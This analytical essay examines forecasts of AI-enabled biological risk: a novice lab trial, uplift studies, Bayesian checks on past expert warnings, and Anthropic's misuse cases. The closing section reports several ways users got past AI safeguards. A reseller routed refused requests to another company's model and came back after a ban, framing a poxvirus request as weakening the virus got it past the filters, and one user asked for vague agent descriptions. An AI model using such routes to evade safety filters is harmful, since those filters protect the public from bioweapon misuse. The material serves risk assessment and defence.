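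A respondent could instead admit to having answered the conditional question carelessly, which would be understandable because people have little reason to think hard about something they don't expect for years. That would remove the inconsistency, but it would also make the 1.5% weaker evidence for everyone, including those who cite it to show that AI is dangerous.

Others will think 1.5% is too low. AI Frontiers argues that virology skills in a public chatbot raise the risk "by orders of magnitude", because hundreds of millions of people could now draw on skills that a few hundred people from top virology programmes had before. This treats access to a chatbot as nearly equivalent to being a virologist, but most of those users have no laboratory, no money for one and no wish to start an epidemic. Righetti's model allows for such obstacles, and in it AI coaching raises the risk only sevenfold.

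Both sides' arguments therefore depend on how much a model's test score translates into practical ability in the lab for the people using it. For beginners, the best evidence so far is the trial with 153 novices, in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed the tasks. A respondent who had forecast 1.5% could reasonably cite that result as a reason to lower the estimate somewhat. It is a weaker reason to ignore the VCT altogether, because a trained biologist can use advice that a beginner can't.

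## How each group predicted a laboratory trial with novices

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how much AI helps people with laboratory work, ran a trial with 153 beginners in the summer of 2025. Before anyone knew the result, FRI asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it. The result came within months, so this is one of the few questions about AI and biology where the groups' forecasts can be checked against what happened.

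### Eight weeks without a teacher

The trial ran from late June to late August in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the participants as mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The organisers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The organisers blocked chatbots for the internet-only group, and nobody in either group could ask another person for help.

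Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked towards stated goals without instructions. They had to find their own methods and request the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones. The warm-up task was measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, and a fifth task was measuring an amount of RNA. The core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants did them separately, with unrelated and harmless materials. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

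Participants had an easier task than a lone attacker in that they had a stocked laboratory and never had to join the stages together. But they had only eight weeks, and the rules forbade studying at home. The share who succeeded is therefore a poor estimate of how many beginners could make a dangerous virus, and the comparison between the two groups of participants is more informative.

Righetti, who built the step-by-step model of attacks, was one of the trial's authors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, was one of its funders and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

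### Four successes against five

The team's preregistered main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The difference is −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one such trial to another, is roughly

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038,

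or 3.8 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +6 points. This shortcut is unreliable when there are so few successes. With a more suitable method, Hong and colleagues get −9.9 to +6.9.

The trial therefore rules out a large effect on this measure. The team had planned for a gain of almost 22 percentage points, which is far outside the interval. But the interval includes the possibility that models roughly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13%. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like this one would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

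### Where the models helped

The group with models did better on all but one of the separate tasks. The success rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the planning assumptions come from Hong and colleagues.

| Task | Internet only | Internet plus models | Assumed in planning (without, with models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | – |
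| Keeping cells alive | 55% | 69% | 53%, 58% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 58.5%, 85.5% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 42%, 63% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | – |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 18.8%, 40.4% |

None of these differences is statistically significant among all 153 participants. The task with cells came closest. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models and 63% of those without succeeded at it, a difference that is significant on its own (P = 0.025). But the team tested four tasks this way without correcting for the number of tests. If models made no difference to any of them, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about 10% (1 − 0.975^4).

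Participants with models also got further before failing, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Those leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through to the end.

The team also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models make a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the preregistered one. Still, the estimate fits the rest of the evidence, which points to a modest benefit.

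That benefit disappears from the main result because of DNA assembly. Fourteen people with models produced the virus, compared with nine without. Only people who had succeeded with cells could attempt to produce it, so anyone who produced the virus but missed the main target must have failed at assembling DNA. This happened to ten people with models and four without.

### What the three groups had predicted

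FRI surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues report for completing all three core tasks. The last column is the difference between the two medians, which only roughly indicates how large an effect people expected.

| | Internet only | Internet plus models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
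| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

All three groups overestimated how well the novices would do, and the virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated it the most. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the virologists mainly in predicting how beginners would do without AI. They missed the internet-only result by one or two percentage points, while the virologists missed it by 23. Both groups overestimated the effect of the models by similar amounts: the superforecasters expected an increase of 8 points and the virologists 10, but the trial found none. In relative terms, the virologists expected the smaller effect. Their medians imply that models would make success 1.3 times as likely, close to the pooled estimate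 of 1.4, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

The evidence that the groups really differed is mixed. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and found P = 0.18 for the internet-only forecast and P = 0.065 for the forecast with models. Comparing superforecasters with all the experts gave P = 0.73 and P = 0.24. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the tests compare averages, and a few very high answers can hide a difference that is clear in the medians.

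Parry and colleagues also resampled the respondents many times and recalculated the medians. The superforecasters had the lowest median, the biosecurity experts the next lowest and the virologists the highest on both forecasts in more than 75% of the resamples. This order is therefore likely to be real, though well short of certain.

Parry and colleagues scored all the respondents on 12 questions about the trial. The 15 most accurate were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of having no virologists in the top 15 of the 77 respondents would be about 1.5%. This is better evidence of a weakness among the virologists than the tests above. However, the scoring also rewarded well-judged ranges around each forecast, which most virologists, unlike superforecasters, have not practised setting.

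All 12 questions depended on how well the same novices did in one trial. A superforecaster who expected them to do poorly would therefore have scored well on many questions because of a single good guess.

### Why specialists expected too much of beginners

Nearly all the beginners virologists have seen had a supervisor, a method that already worked in that laboratory and someone to tell them what to order. Students who join a laboratory have also usually chosen the subject and passed courses in it. A virologist who recalled how quickly new students learn would have used the wrong reference class for people working alone with a search engine.

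Practice also makes people less aware of the skills they use. Someone who has assembled DNA hundreds of times may no longer notice small decisions, such as which of several similar materials to use. The team made the same mistake in its planning assumptions, after consulting experts and running pilots. Its estimate for keeping cells alive without models (53%) was almost exactly right, but it assumed a success rate three times too high for assembling DNA and more than three times too high for producing the virus.

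The superforecasters may have had an easier way to arrive at a low forecast. A beginner has to succeed at three difficult tasks in a row, and even a 40% chance at each gives only a 6% chance of completing all three if they are independent. In the trial they were not independent. Without models, 18% of participants assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. About 2% would have done both if the two were unrelated, but 6.6% did, because the same capable people tended to succeed at each. Hong and colleagues add that forecasters of social-science experiments usually overestimate the effect of whatever the experiment tests. Anyone who knew this could have lowered their forecast for the models without knowing any biology.

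These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them on the respondents. They also apply only to predictions about how beginners do when working alone. A virologist who predicts that poorly may still be a good judge of how contagious an engineered virus could be.

### How the result changed estimates of risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Both times, Parry and colleagues asked them to estimate the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

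The direction of this change is more certain than its size. If people who changed their minds had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split as uneven as 26 to 9 would happen less than 1% of the time. The size is measured by the medians, which are less reliable. The main text of the post gives 0.3% as the first-survey median for all 77 respondents, but a footnote gives 0.3% as the median for the 65 who returned and implies 0.2% for all 77. If the footnote is right, leaving out 12 people changes the median as much as the trial result did.

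Among the 15 most accurate respondents, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Six lowered their estimate, eight kept it and one raised it. They had started lower than the other respondents, but that may be more because two-thirds of them were superforecasters than because they were accurate.

The result surprised most respondents but lowered their estimate of the risk by only a third, in part because beginners are only one source of the danger. The respondents also estimated the risk of an outbreak under different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded both with and without models. It rose to 0.7% if 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half succeeded with models. A fivefold rise in beginners' success therefore slightly more than doubled the estimated risk.

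Righetti's model of lone attackers gives nearly the same answer. In it, trained biologists account for 0.0059 expected attacks a year and everyone else for 0.0019. Multiplying only the second figure by five gives

(0.0059 + 5 × 0.0019) / (0.0059 + 0.0019) ≈ 2.0.

The agreement may be partly luck, since the survey also covered accidents and larger groups. But it shows that a person can consider the need for laboratory skill a serious obstacle and still expect the risk to rise much less than fivefold.

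The forecast risk if a second trial also disappoints, 0.3%, is oddly higher than the 0.2% that people gave without assuming anything about a repeat. Someone who expects the risk to be at least 0.3% whatever the repeat finds should not give 0.2% overall. The medians may come from different groups of people, or some people may have answered carelessly. Either way, the 0.7% should be compared with the 0.3%, which comes from the same set of questions, rather than with the 0.2%.

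### Beginners at a computer

The computer-based study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the same month as the trial, seems to contradict it. Models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, roughly three and a half times as many correct answers. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is a ratio of odds.

In the study, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming experience typically did one longer task each. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the corresponding scores were 10.4%, 41.3% and 31.0%. On a molecular biology test, experts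 scored 32.5%, higher than the 25.3% for beginners with models.

The experts could use any resource except colleagues and language models, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The comparison therefore shows that a beginner with a model can outscore an expert without one. An expert with a model might do better than either. Most of the written tests also had a small sample of ten people, though each person answered many questions.

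One task showed no benefit from models. People with models scored 53%, and those without scored 58%. Everyone attempting the task received the published paper that described the central method, and the study suggests that models helped less because participants had to read the information rather than search for it. This result is consistent with much of the benefit on other tasks coming from finding the right information, but it is weak evidence because an error in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the task.

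The two studies measured different things. In a written test, the model can produce the answer and the beginner only has to pass it on. In the laboratory trial, a person had to notice that something had gone wrong, describe the problem well enough for the model to help, judge whether the advice was sound and then carry it out.

### Hand skill or bad advice

The trial's results by task don't fit well with many readers' conclusion that it proved tacit knowledge still protects against misuse. Keeping cells alive depends on clean technique and a trained eye, yet it was the core task where most people succeeded and where models seemed to help most. Models gave no visible advantage in assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in planning at a computer.

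*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looks for the reason in the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having requested the right materials for the DNA task. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed during the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% out of 56.

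Wrong advice from the models was one cause of the bad plans. This weakens the claim that a lack of manual skill held people back, but doesn't refute it, because at least 17 people with a workable plan still failed. Those who found a workable plan were probably more capable than the rest, so 41% is an upper estimate of the success rate the others would have had with better advice.

Even if better advice on DNA assembly had enabled all ten people who produced the virus but failed at assembly to complete both, 14 of the 77 (18%) would have finished all three core tasks. That is close to the superforecasters' forecast of 16%, but still well below the median respondent's 27% and the virologists' 40%.

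Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue more broadly against relying on inexperience for protection. They rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it, carrying out a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. In their view, people who cite tacit knowledge as a barrier treat these skills as equally hard, although the simplest routes to harm need only the basic ones. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, compete each year to engineer organisms.

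The trial is a better test of learning alone than degrees and competitions, which mostly show what people can learn with teachers. It supports part of the argument, since half the participants passed the warm-up in measuring liquids within about three days, and more than half learned to keep cells alive. But about a fifth never passed the warm-up in eight weeks, and fewer than one in five completed either of the harder core tasks. The argument would be strong if making a dangerous virus required only basic techniques. If it also requires planning several stages and working out why one failed, beginners still face a serious obstacle, and the dispute is then about how much of that work a model can take over.

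Participants' opinions suggest that mid-2025 models helped less than people had hoped. Participants with and without models most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what a technique looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Heavy users did no better than light users on the task with cells. This could mean that the models could offer little more help, or that four hours of training had not taught people how to use them well enough.

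In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a member of the trial team takes seriously the possibility that a short trial understates what a model will eventually let a beginner do. People may need months to learn to use a new model well, and other developers may need months to build tools around it. The post nevertheless concludes that the risk from current AI was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests.

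### Newer models and a repeat of the trial

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle poorly worded requests better, but planning remains a weakness. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests whether models can plan DNA assembly from start to finish, the best system, GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable full procedure only 27% of the time. It failed all ten attempts on 14 of 50 such tasks. Most failures were near misses that an experienced biologist would have caught but a beginner working alone probably would not.

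These results are compatible, because choosing correctly from a supplied set of materials is easier than planning a whole procedure. They suggest that newer models would help beginners more than the mid-2025 models did, but written tests had also suggested that the mid-2025 models would help more than they did.

Only another trial can settle this question. Active Site has committed to repeating the study, and METR proposes running a new trial every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with stronger models as future work.

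Parry and colleagues have already collected forecasts for repeats of the trial. After learning the first result, the median respondent expected 7% of participants with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and half the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, the only result in that range is five successes, one more than in 2025. These best guesses don't show the full range each respondent thought possible, but they do show that most respondents stayed close to the result of a single trial. For 2030, the median was 11%, and three-quarters of respondents expected 15% or less. If newer models had got the ten people who failed at DNA assembly through that task, that alone would have raised the 2025 result above 15%.

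## What years without an attack can show, and how earlier expert warnings fared

It is hard to tell whether the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3% or 1.5%, because an epidemic is unlikely in any given year at either figure. Years without one favour the lower figure only slightly. Earlier experts also estimated the probability of biological attacks by certain dates, some of which have passed. Their forecasts allow a rough check on whether people in this field tend to exaggerate.

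### How little a quiet year settles

Bayes' rule describes how far evidence should move someone who is choosing between two estimates. Work out how probable each estimate made the thing that happened, divide one probability by the other, and multiply the old odds by the result:

new odds = old odds × (probability on the first estimate / probability on the second).

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts put the chance of an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists, which it has since done. The chance of a year without an epidemic is 99.7% if the lower figure is right and 98.5% if the higher one is. The ratio between these is 1.012, so after one such year, someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right would give the lower one a 50.3% chance.

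After n quiet years, the factor is (0.997/0.985)^n. Ten years give 1.13, and it takes 57 years to reach 2. To favour the lower figure by 20 to 1 takes

ln 20 / ln(0.997/0.985) ≈ 247 years.

A single epidemic would be five times as probable under the higher figure, which is enough to cancel the evidence from 133 years without one. It still wouldn't prove the higher figure right, since someone who had given that figure a 20% chance of being correct would raise the chance only to 56%.

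People might also never agree on whether an epidemic was human-caused. Suppose a person who accepts the 0.3% figure thinks there is a 30% chance that people caused a new pandemic. If the 1.5% figure is right, human-caused pandemics are five times as common, so the same pandemic is 5 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 2.2 times as probable. The disputed case would therefore favour the higher figure by 2.2 to 1, rather than the 5 to 1 of a confirmed human-caused pandemic.

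The table applies the same method to some of the 2022 tournament's questions, with the superforecasters' median as the lower estimate and the biorisk experts' median as the higher. The probabilities in the last row come from the expected numbers of attacks (2 and 3.4), assuming attacks occur independently.

| Event | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | If it doesn't happen, favours the lower by | If it happens, favours the higher by |
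|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, within ten years | 3% | 14% | 1.13 | 4.7 |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% | 1.02 | 3.8 |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% | 1.07 | 2.6 |
| Bioweapon attack kills at least 1,000 people by 2050 | 86% | 97% | 4.1 | 1.1 |

If humanity reaches 2100 without an engineered catastrophe, that will barely favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.8% over the experts' 3%. Smaller events are a better test because both groups expected them. If no bioweapon attack kills 1,000 people by 2050, that will favour the superforecasters by about 4 to 1, but it will also count against their forecast, which gave that outcome only a 14% chance.

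These calculations assume a constant yearly risk, which is unrealistic over 247 years because AI is expected to keep changing. The decades before 2025 don't help in choosing between 0.3% and 1.5%, because the higher figure applies only once AI has matched the virologists. Two years without an attack since then would favor the lower figure by a factor of only 1.02.

### What Senator Lugar's experts expected

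In late 2004 and early 2005, US senator Richard Lugar asked specialists in weapons proliferation and national security about attacks with weapons of mass destruction. His staff approached 132 people whom he or the staff knew, and 85 replied. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reanalyse the answers in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

One question concerned the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". For the next five years, the median answer was 10% and the average 19.7%. For the next ten, the median was 20% and the average 32.6%, with answers ranging from 0 to 100%. Both deadlines had passed by the time Booker and colleagues wrote, and no such attack had occurred.

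Lugar also asked about other weapons. The last row of the table combines the four answers as if the attacks were independent.

| Attack within ten years | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 40% | 39.8% |
| At least one of the four | 67% | 80% |

Lugar's own report put the combined risk as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where those figures came from. Combining the medians as above gives 48% and 67%, so Lugar's staff may have done the same and rounded up.

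Booker and colleagues report that none of the four kinds of attack took place. They conclude that the experts predicted poorly, and on the ten-year biological question they count only the roughly 1% who answered zero as correct. That is too harsh, because a person who gives an attack a 20% chance thinks it probably won't happen. Under the Brier rule, counting both outcomes, that answer scores (0.2 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.08, which is respectable on a scale where 2 is the worst score. Only the experts who answered 80% or 100% were badly wrong.

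A better criticism of the survey is that many answers don't seem to have been careful estimates. On most of the questions about attacks, Booker and colleagues found significantly more answers in the fifties than in the ranges on either side, probably because many people wrote 50%. Some of them may have meant they had no idea. The survey also didn't define "major" or "numerous", so people could have disagreed about whether an attack with 30 deaths counted.

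Lugar warned readers that the survey was not a scientific poll, and he wanted it to draw attention to proliferation. Most who cited the survey ignored the warning. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cite it, and only 14 explicitly criticise its methods or results. One critic, the Wall Street Journal columnist Carl Bialik, argued in 2005 that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating risk, because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable.

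### The 2008 commission's five-year warning

Congress set up the bipartisan Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which published *World at Risk* in December 2008. The commission's later progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking*, repeats the central forecast that, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The chairman, former senator Bob Graham, told Congress that the forecast covered nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons (*Statement of Senator Bob Graham*). In a follow-up to President Obama, the commission (2010) added that the weapon was more likely to be biological.

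The forecast drew immediate objections. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* said that the commission's only explanation for "more likely than not", in over 100 pages, was that it had talked to many experts. The Arms Control Association reported that Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, had criticised the prediction, although the commission later called its assessment unanimous.

The deadline passed without a mass-casualty attack of the kind the commission had in mind, but the forecast may not have failed on its literal wording. In April 2013, someone mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator. Nobody died, but the forecast required only that terrorists use a weapon of mass destruction, and American law treats ricin as a biological weapon. Because a few poisoned letters could make the forecast true, it is of little help in estimating the risk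 of an epidemic.

The forecast opens with "unless," so a defender can also excuse it by saying that governments did act. The commission apparently didn't think they had done enough by January 2010, because it was still issuing the same warning with about four of the five years left. The forecast was poor if governments did too little after that, and nobody can score it if they did enough, because it gave no probability for that case.

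### A Delphi survey and an unsettled bet

*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, Science, August 2015) reports a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of one another's views in between. The US government was then examining research that might make pathogens more dangerous. Boddie and colleagues argued that judging the security risk of such research first requires estimating how likely bioweapons are to threaten the country, a kind of assessment they described as "fraught with uncertainty". The decade since then without a mass-casualty attack is evidence against any panelist's confident prediction of one in that time, but very weak evidence against a panelist whose main fear was that legitimate research would gradually become easier to misuse.

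The astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker made a more precise bet in 2017. According to UnHerd, Rees would win $400 if "bioterror or bioerror" caused a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning no later than 31 December 2020. The bet did not state a probability. If the stakes were equal, someone in Rees's position who was betting only for money would have to think the event more likely than not, but people also make small public bets to draw attention to a danger.

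Pinker argued from base rates and motives. He counted only the Oregon salad-bar poisonings and the anthrax letters as successful bioterror attacks, and together they killed five people. He also thought that very few people want senseless destruction, since otherwise every city would see bombings and sabotage daily.

COVID-19 began before the bet's deadline and easily passed a million casualties within six months, since the terms count people who need hospital treatment. Rees wins if the virus escaped from a laboratory, which would count as "bioerror", and Pinker wins if it spread naturally from animals. In June 2021, Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, revisited the wager in the New Statesman under a headline about whether it was time to decide a winner. The bet was still open then, and the origin of the virus remains in dispute. A win for Rees would not be evidence about terrorists,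 but it would matter for the Forecasting Research Institute's question, which counts accidents.

### How much the missed warnings count against experts

Of the earlier expert warnings, only the Lugar survey's numerical forecasts covered a clearly biological event and reached their deadline without dispute over what had happened. They can be used to test the suspicion that the panel exaggerated every risk fivefold.

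The panel's median estimate of biological risk implied an 80% chance of a decade without an attack. If the true risk was a fifth as large, the chance was 96%, so a quiet decade is only 1.2 times as likely if the panel exaggerated to that degree. For all four weapons together, the medians implied a 33% chance of a quiet decade, compared with 82% if each risk was a fifth as large, which raises the ratio to 2.5. Using averages instead of medians raises it to 3.8. Based on the four-weapon ratios, someone who began with even odds would now think it 72% to 79% likely that the panel exaggerated.

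Those figures treat the four kinds of attack as independent, which they may not have been. If terrorist groups were too weak or too uninterested to use any unusual weapon, that alone would explain all four results. In the extreme case, where any decade with one of the less likely attacks would also have had a dirty bomb, the factor falls to about 1.5. The commission's forecast adds hardly any independent evidence, because its five years fall within the survey's ten.

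The failed warnings are therefore modest evidence against the older experts, but one decade without an attack can't prove that specialists always raise false alarms.

Defenders of the warnings reply that the warnings may have prompted the precautions that kept people safe. This is a fair defence of the commission, whose forecast applied only if the world failed to act. It is weaker for Lugar's respondents, who gave an unconditional probability of an attack and so should already have allowed for whatever governments were likely to do, including in response to surveys like theirs. The defence could still work if governments did much more than the respondents expected. That may be true for some of them, since 79% of those who answered thought their own country was spending too little on preventing proliferation.

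More spending doesn't always reduce danger, either. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which accused the commission of exaggerating, points out that the anthrax in the 2001 letters appears to have come from an American biodefence laboratory. The Center considers the letters poor evidence of what terrorists could do, because that laboratory could produce material far beyond their abilities. The letters also suggest that a larger biodefence programme gives more people access to dangerous material.

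Another reply is that these were different people answering different questions. Lugar's panelists were mostly policy specialists, and most of them probably knew less about laboratory work than the biologists in the later survey. They considered attacks with "numerous" deaths, not epidemics with over 100,000, and nobody asked them about AI. Their errors are some reason to suspect that both groups tend to exaggerate, but they can't show how much another group does so.

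Correcting the older figures also makes the newer ones harder to explain. A ten-year risk of 20% is about 2.2% a year, and a fivefold reduction in the ten-year figure, to 4%, brings the yearly risk to 0.4%. Only a small share of attacks with numerous deaths would kill 100,000 people. If the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that large is 0.3%, then much of it must come from accidents, or the danger must have grown since 2005.

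### Recent ricin cases

Failed attempts are more common than successful attacks, so they could reveal a change in the risk sooner. Prosecutors brought two ricin cases in the autumn of 2026. India's counter-terrorism agency charged a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men with planning to poison people in public places, and alleges that they worked with Islamic State handlers abroad (IBTimes UK, *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning*, 2026). In Ohio, a federal grand jury indicted a 34-year-old man for possessing ricin (Phillips, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, 2026). The courts may reject these accusations.

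If the Indian charges are true, a person with medical training was willing to kill strangers indiscriminately. That is evidence about how many people would attack, the most uncertain step in Righetti's model. The Ohio charges are weaker evidence, because possessing a poison isn't the same as planning a massacre. Neither case shows an ability to start an epidemic. Ricin doesn't spread from person to person, so an attacker has to reach each victim separately. Someone who chooses ricin may not want a contagious weapon, or may want one but know they can't get it.

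Two cases within a month also don't establish a trend. The police may have become better at finding such people, and nobody knows how many cases they miss.

### Five cases from Anthropic's records

AI companies can see some activity that never reaches a court. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* in September 2026. The report covers accounts the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its case studies concern biology. All five involve working scientists whose research could lead to medicines or vaccines but could also support weapons. Anthropic withholds their names, institutions and countries.

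The amount of help they received varied:

- A platform resold access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. One request was for help with a grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, to be done at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the exchanges about the application, but the platform sent refused requests to a competitor's model. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit write-ups of the research.
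- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges that they gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.
- A customer of another reseller had a much stronger model, Opus 5, draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
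- Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins in state-supported programmes with largely medical aims. The filters, which Anthropic built mainly to keep known weapons out of the hands of novices, let most of this through. One of the researchers asked Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports.

In *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary on the cases, Gounder (2026) summarizes them by saying that the company "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats". That gives the filters too much credit, since Anthropic says Claude helped to some degree in every case. Gounder makes a sounder point that the company acted voluntarily and that no law provides comparable protection.

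Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. They hid where they were, but a researcher with a peaceful project would have had to do the same to use Claude from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. The request for vague descriptions is more suspicious, although scientists also keep unpublished or state-funded work confidential for ordinary reasons. Even a scientist's honest intentions may not rule out harm. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, most of whose thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A chat log can show what a user asked for and sometimes what the user believed, but the people who decide how to use the results may never appear in it.

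The cases provide even less evidence about ability. Nobody compared these scientists with similar ones who had no AI, so the estimates of how much Claude helped are Anthropic's own judgement. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a specialist time, but it doesn't show that the experiments would work. The users already had training, and at least some had access to laboratories and pathogens, so the cases can't show what a beginner could do. They fit better with the worry that AI will speed up skilled people.

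Research of this kind can also cause harm by accident, which Anthropic mentions as one of the dangers of the bird flu work. If AI enables more such experiments, the risk could rise without any increase in the number of people who want to cause harm.

Anthropic presents the cases as evidence of determined efforts by scientists linked to certain states to get around its controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats". That reading is reasonable, though the company has a commercial interest in its remedy of offering its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. It also chose the cases because they were notable. A separate 30-day check of activity linked to adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

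These disclosures should change little for someone choosing between 0.3% and 1.5%. Scientists everywhere now use chatbots, including some who work on dangerous pathogens, so Anthropic would probably have found cases like these whichever figure was right. A rise in the number of cases might be more informative, but Anthropic knows of no company that had published such evidence before, so there is no earlier count to compare with.
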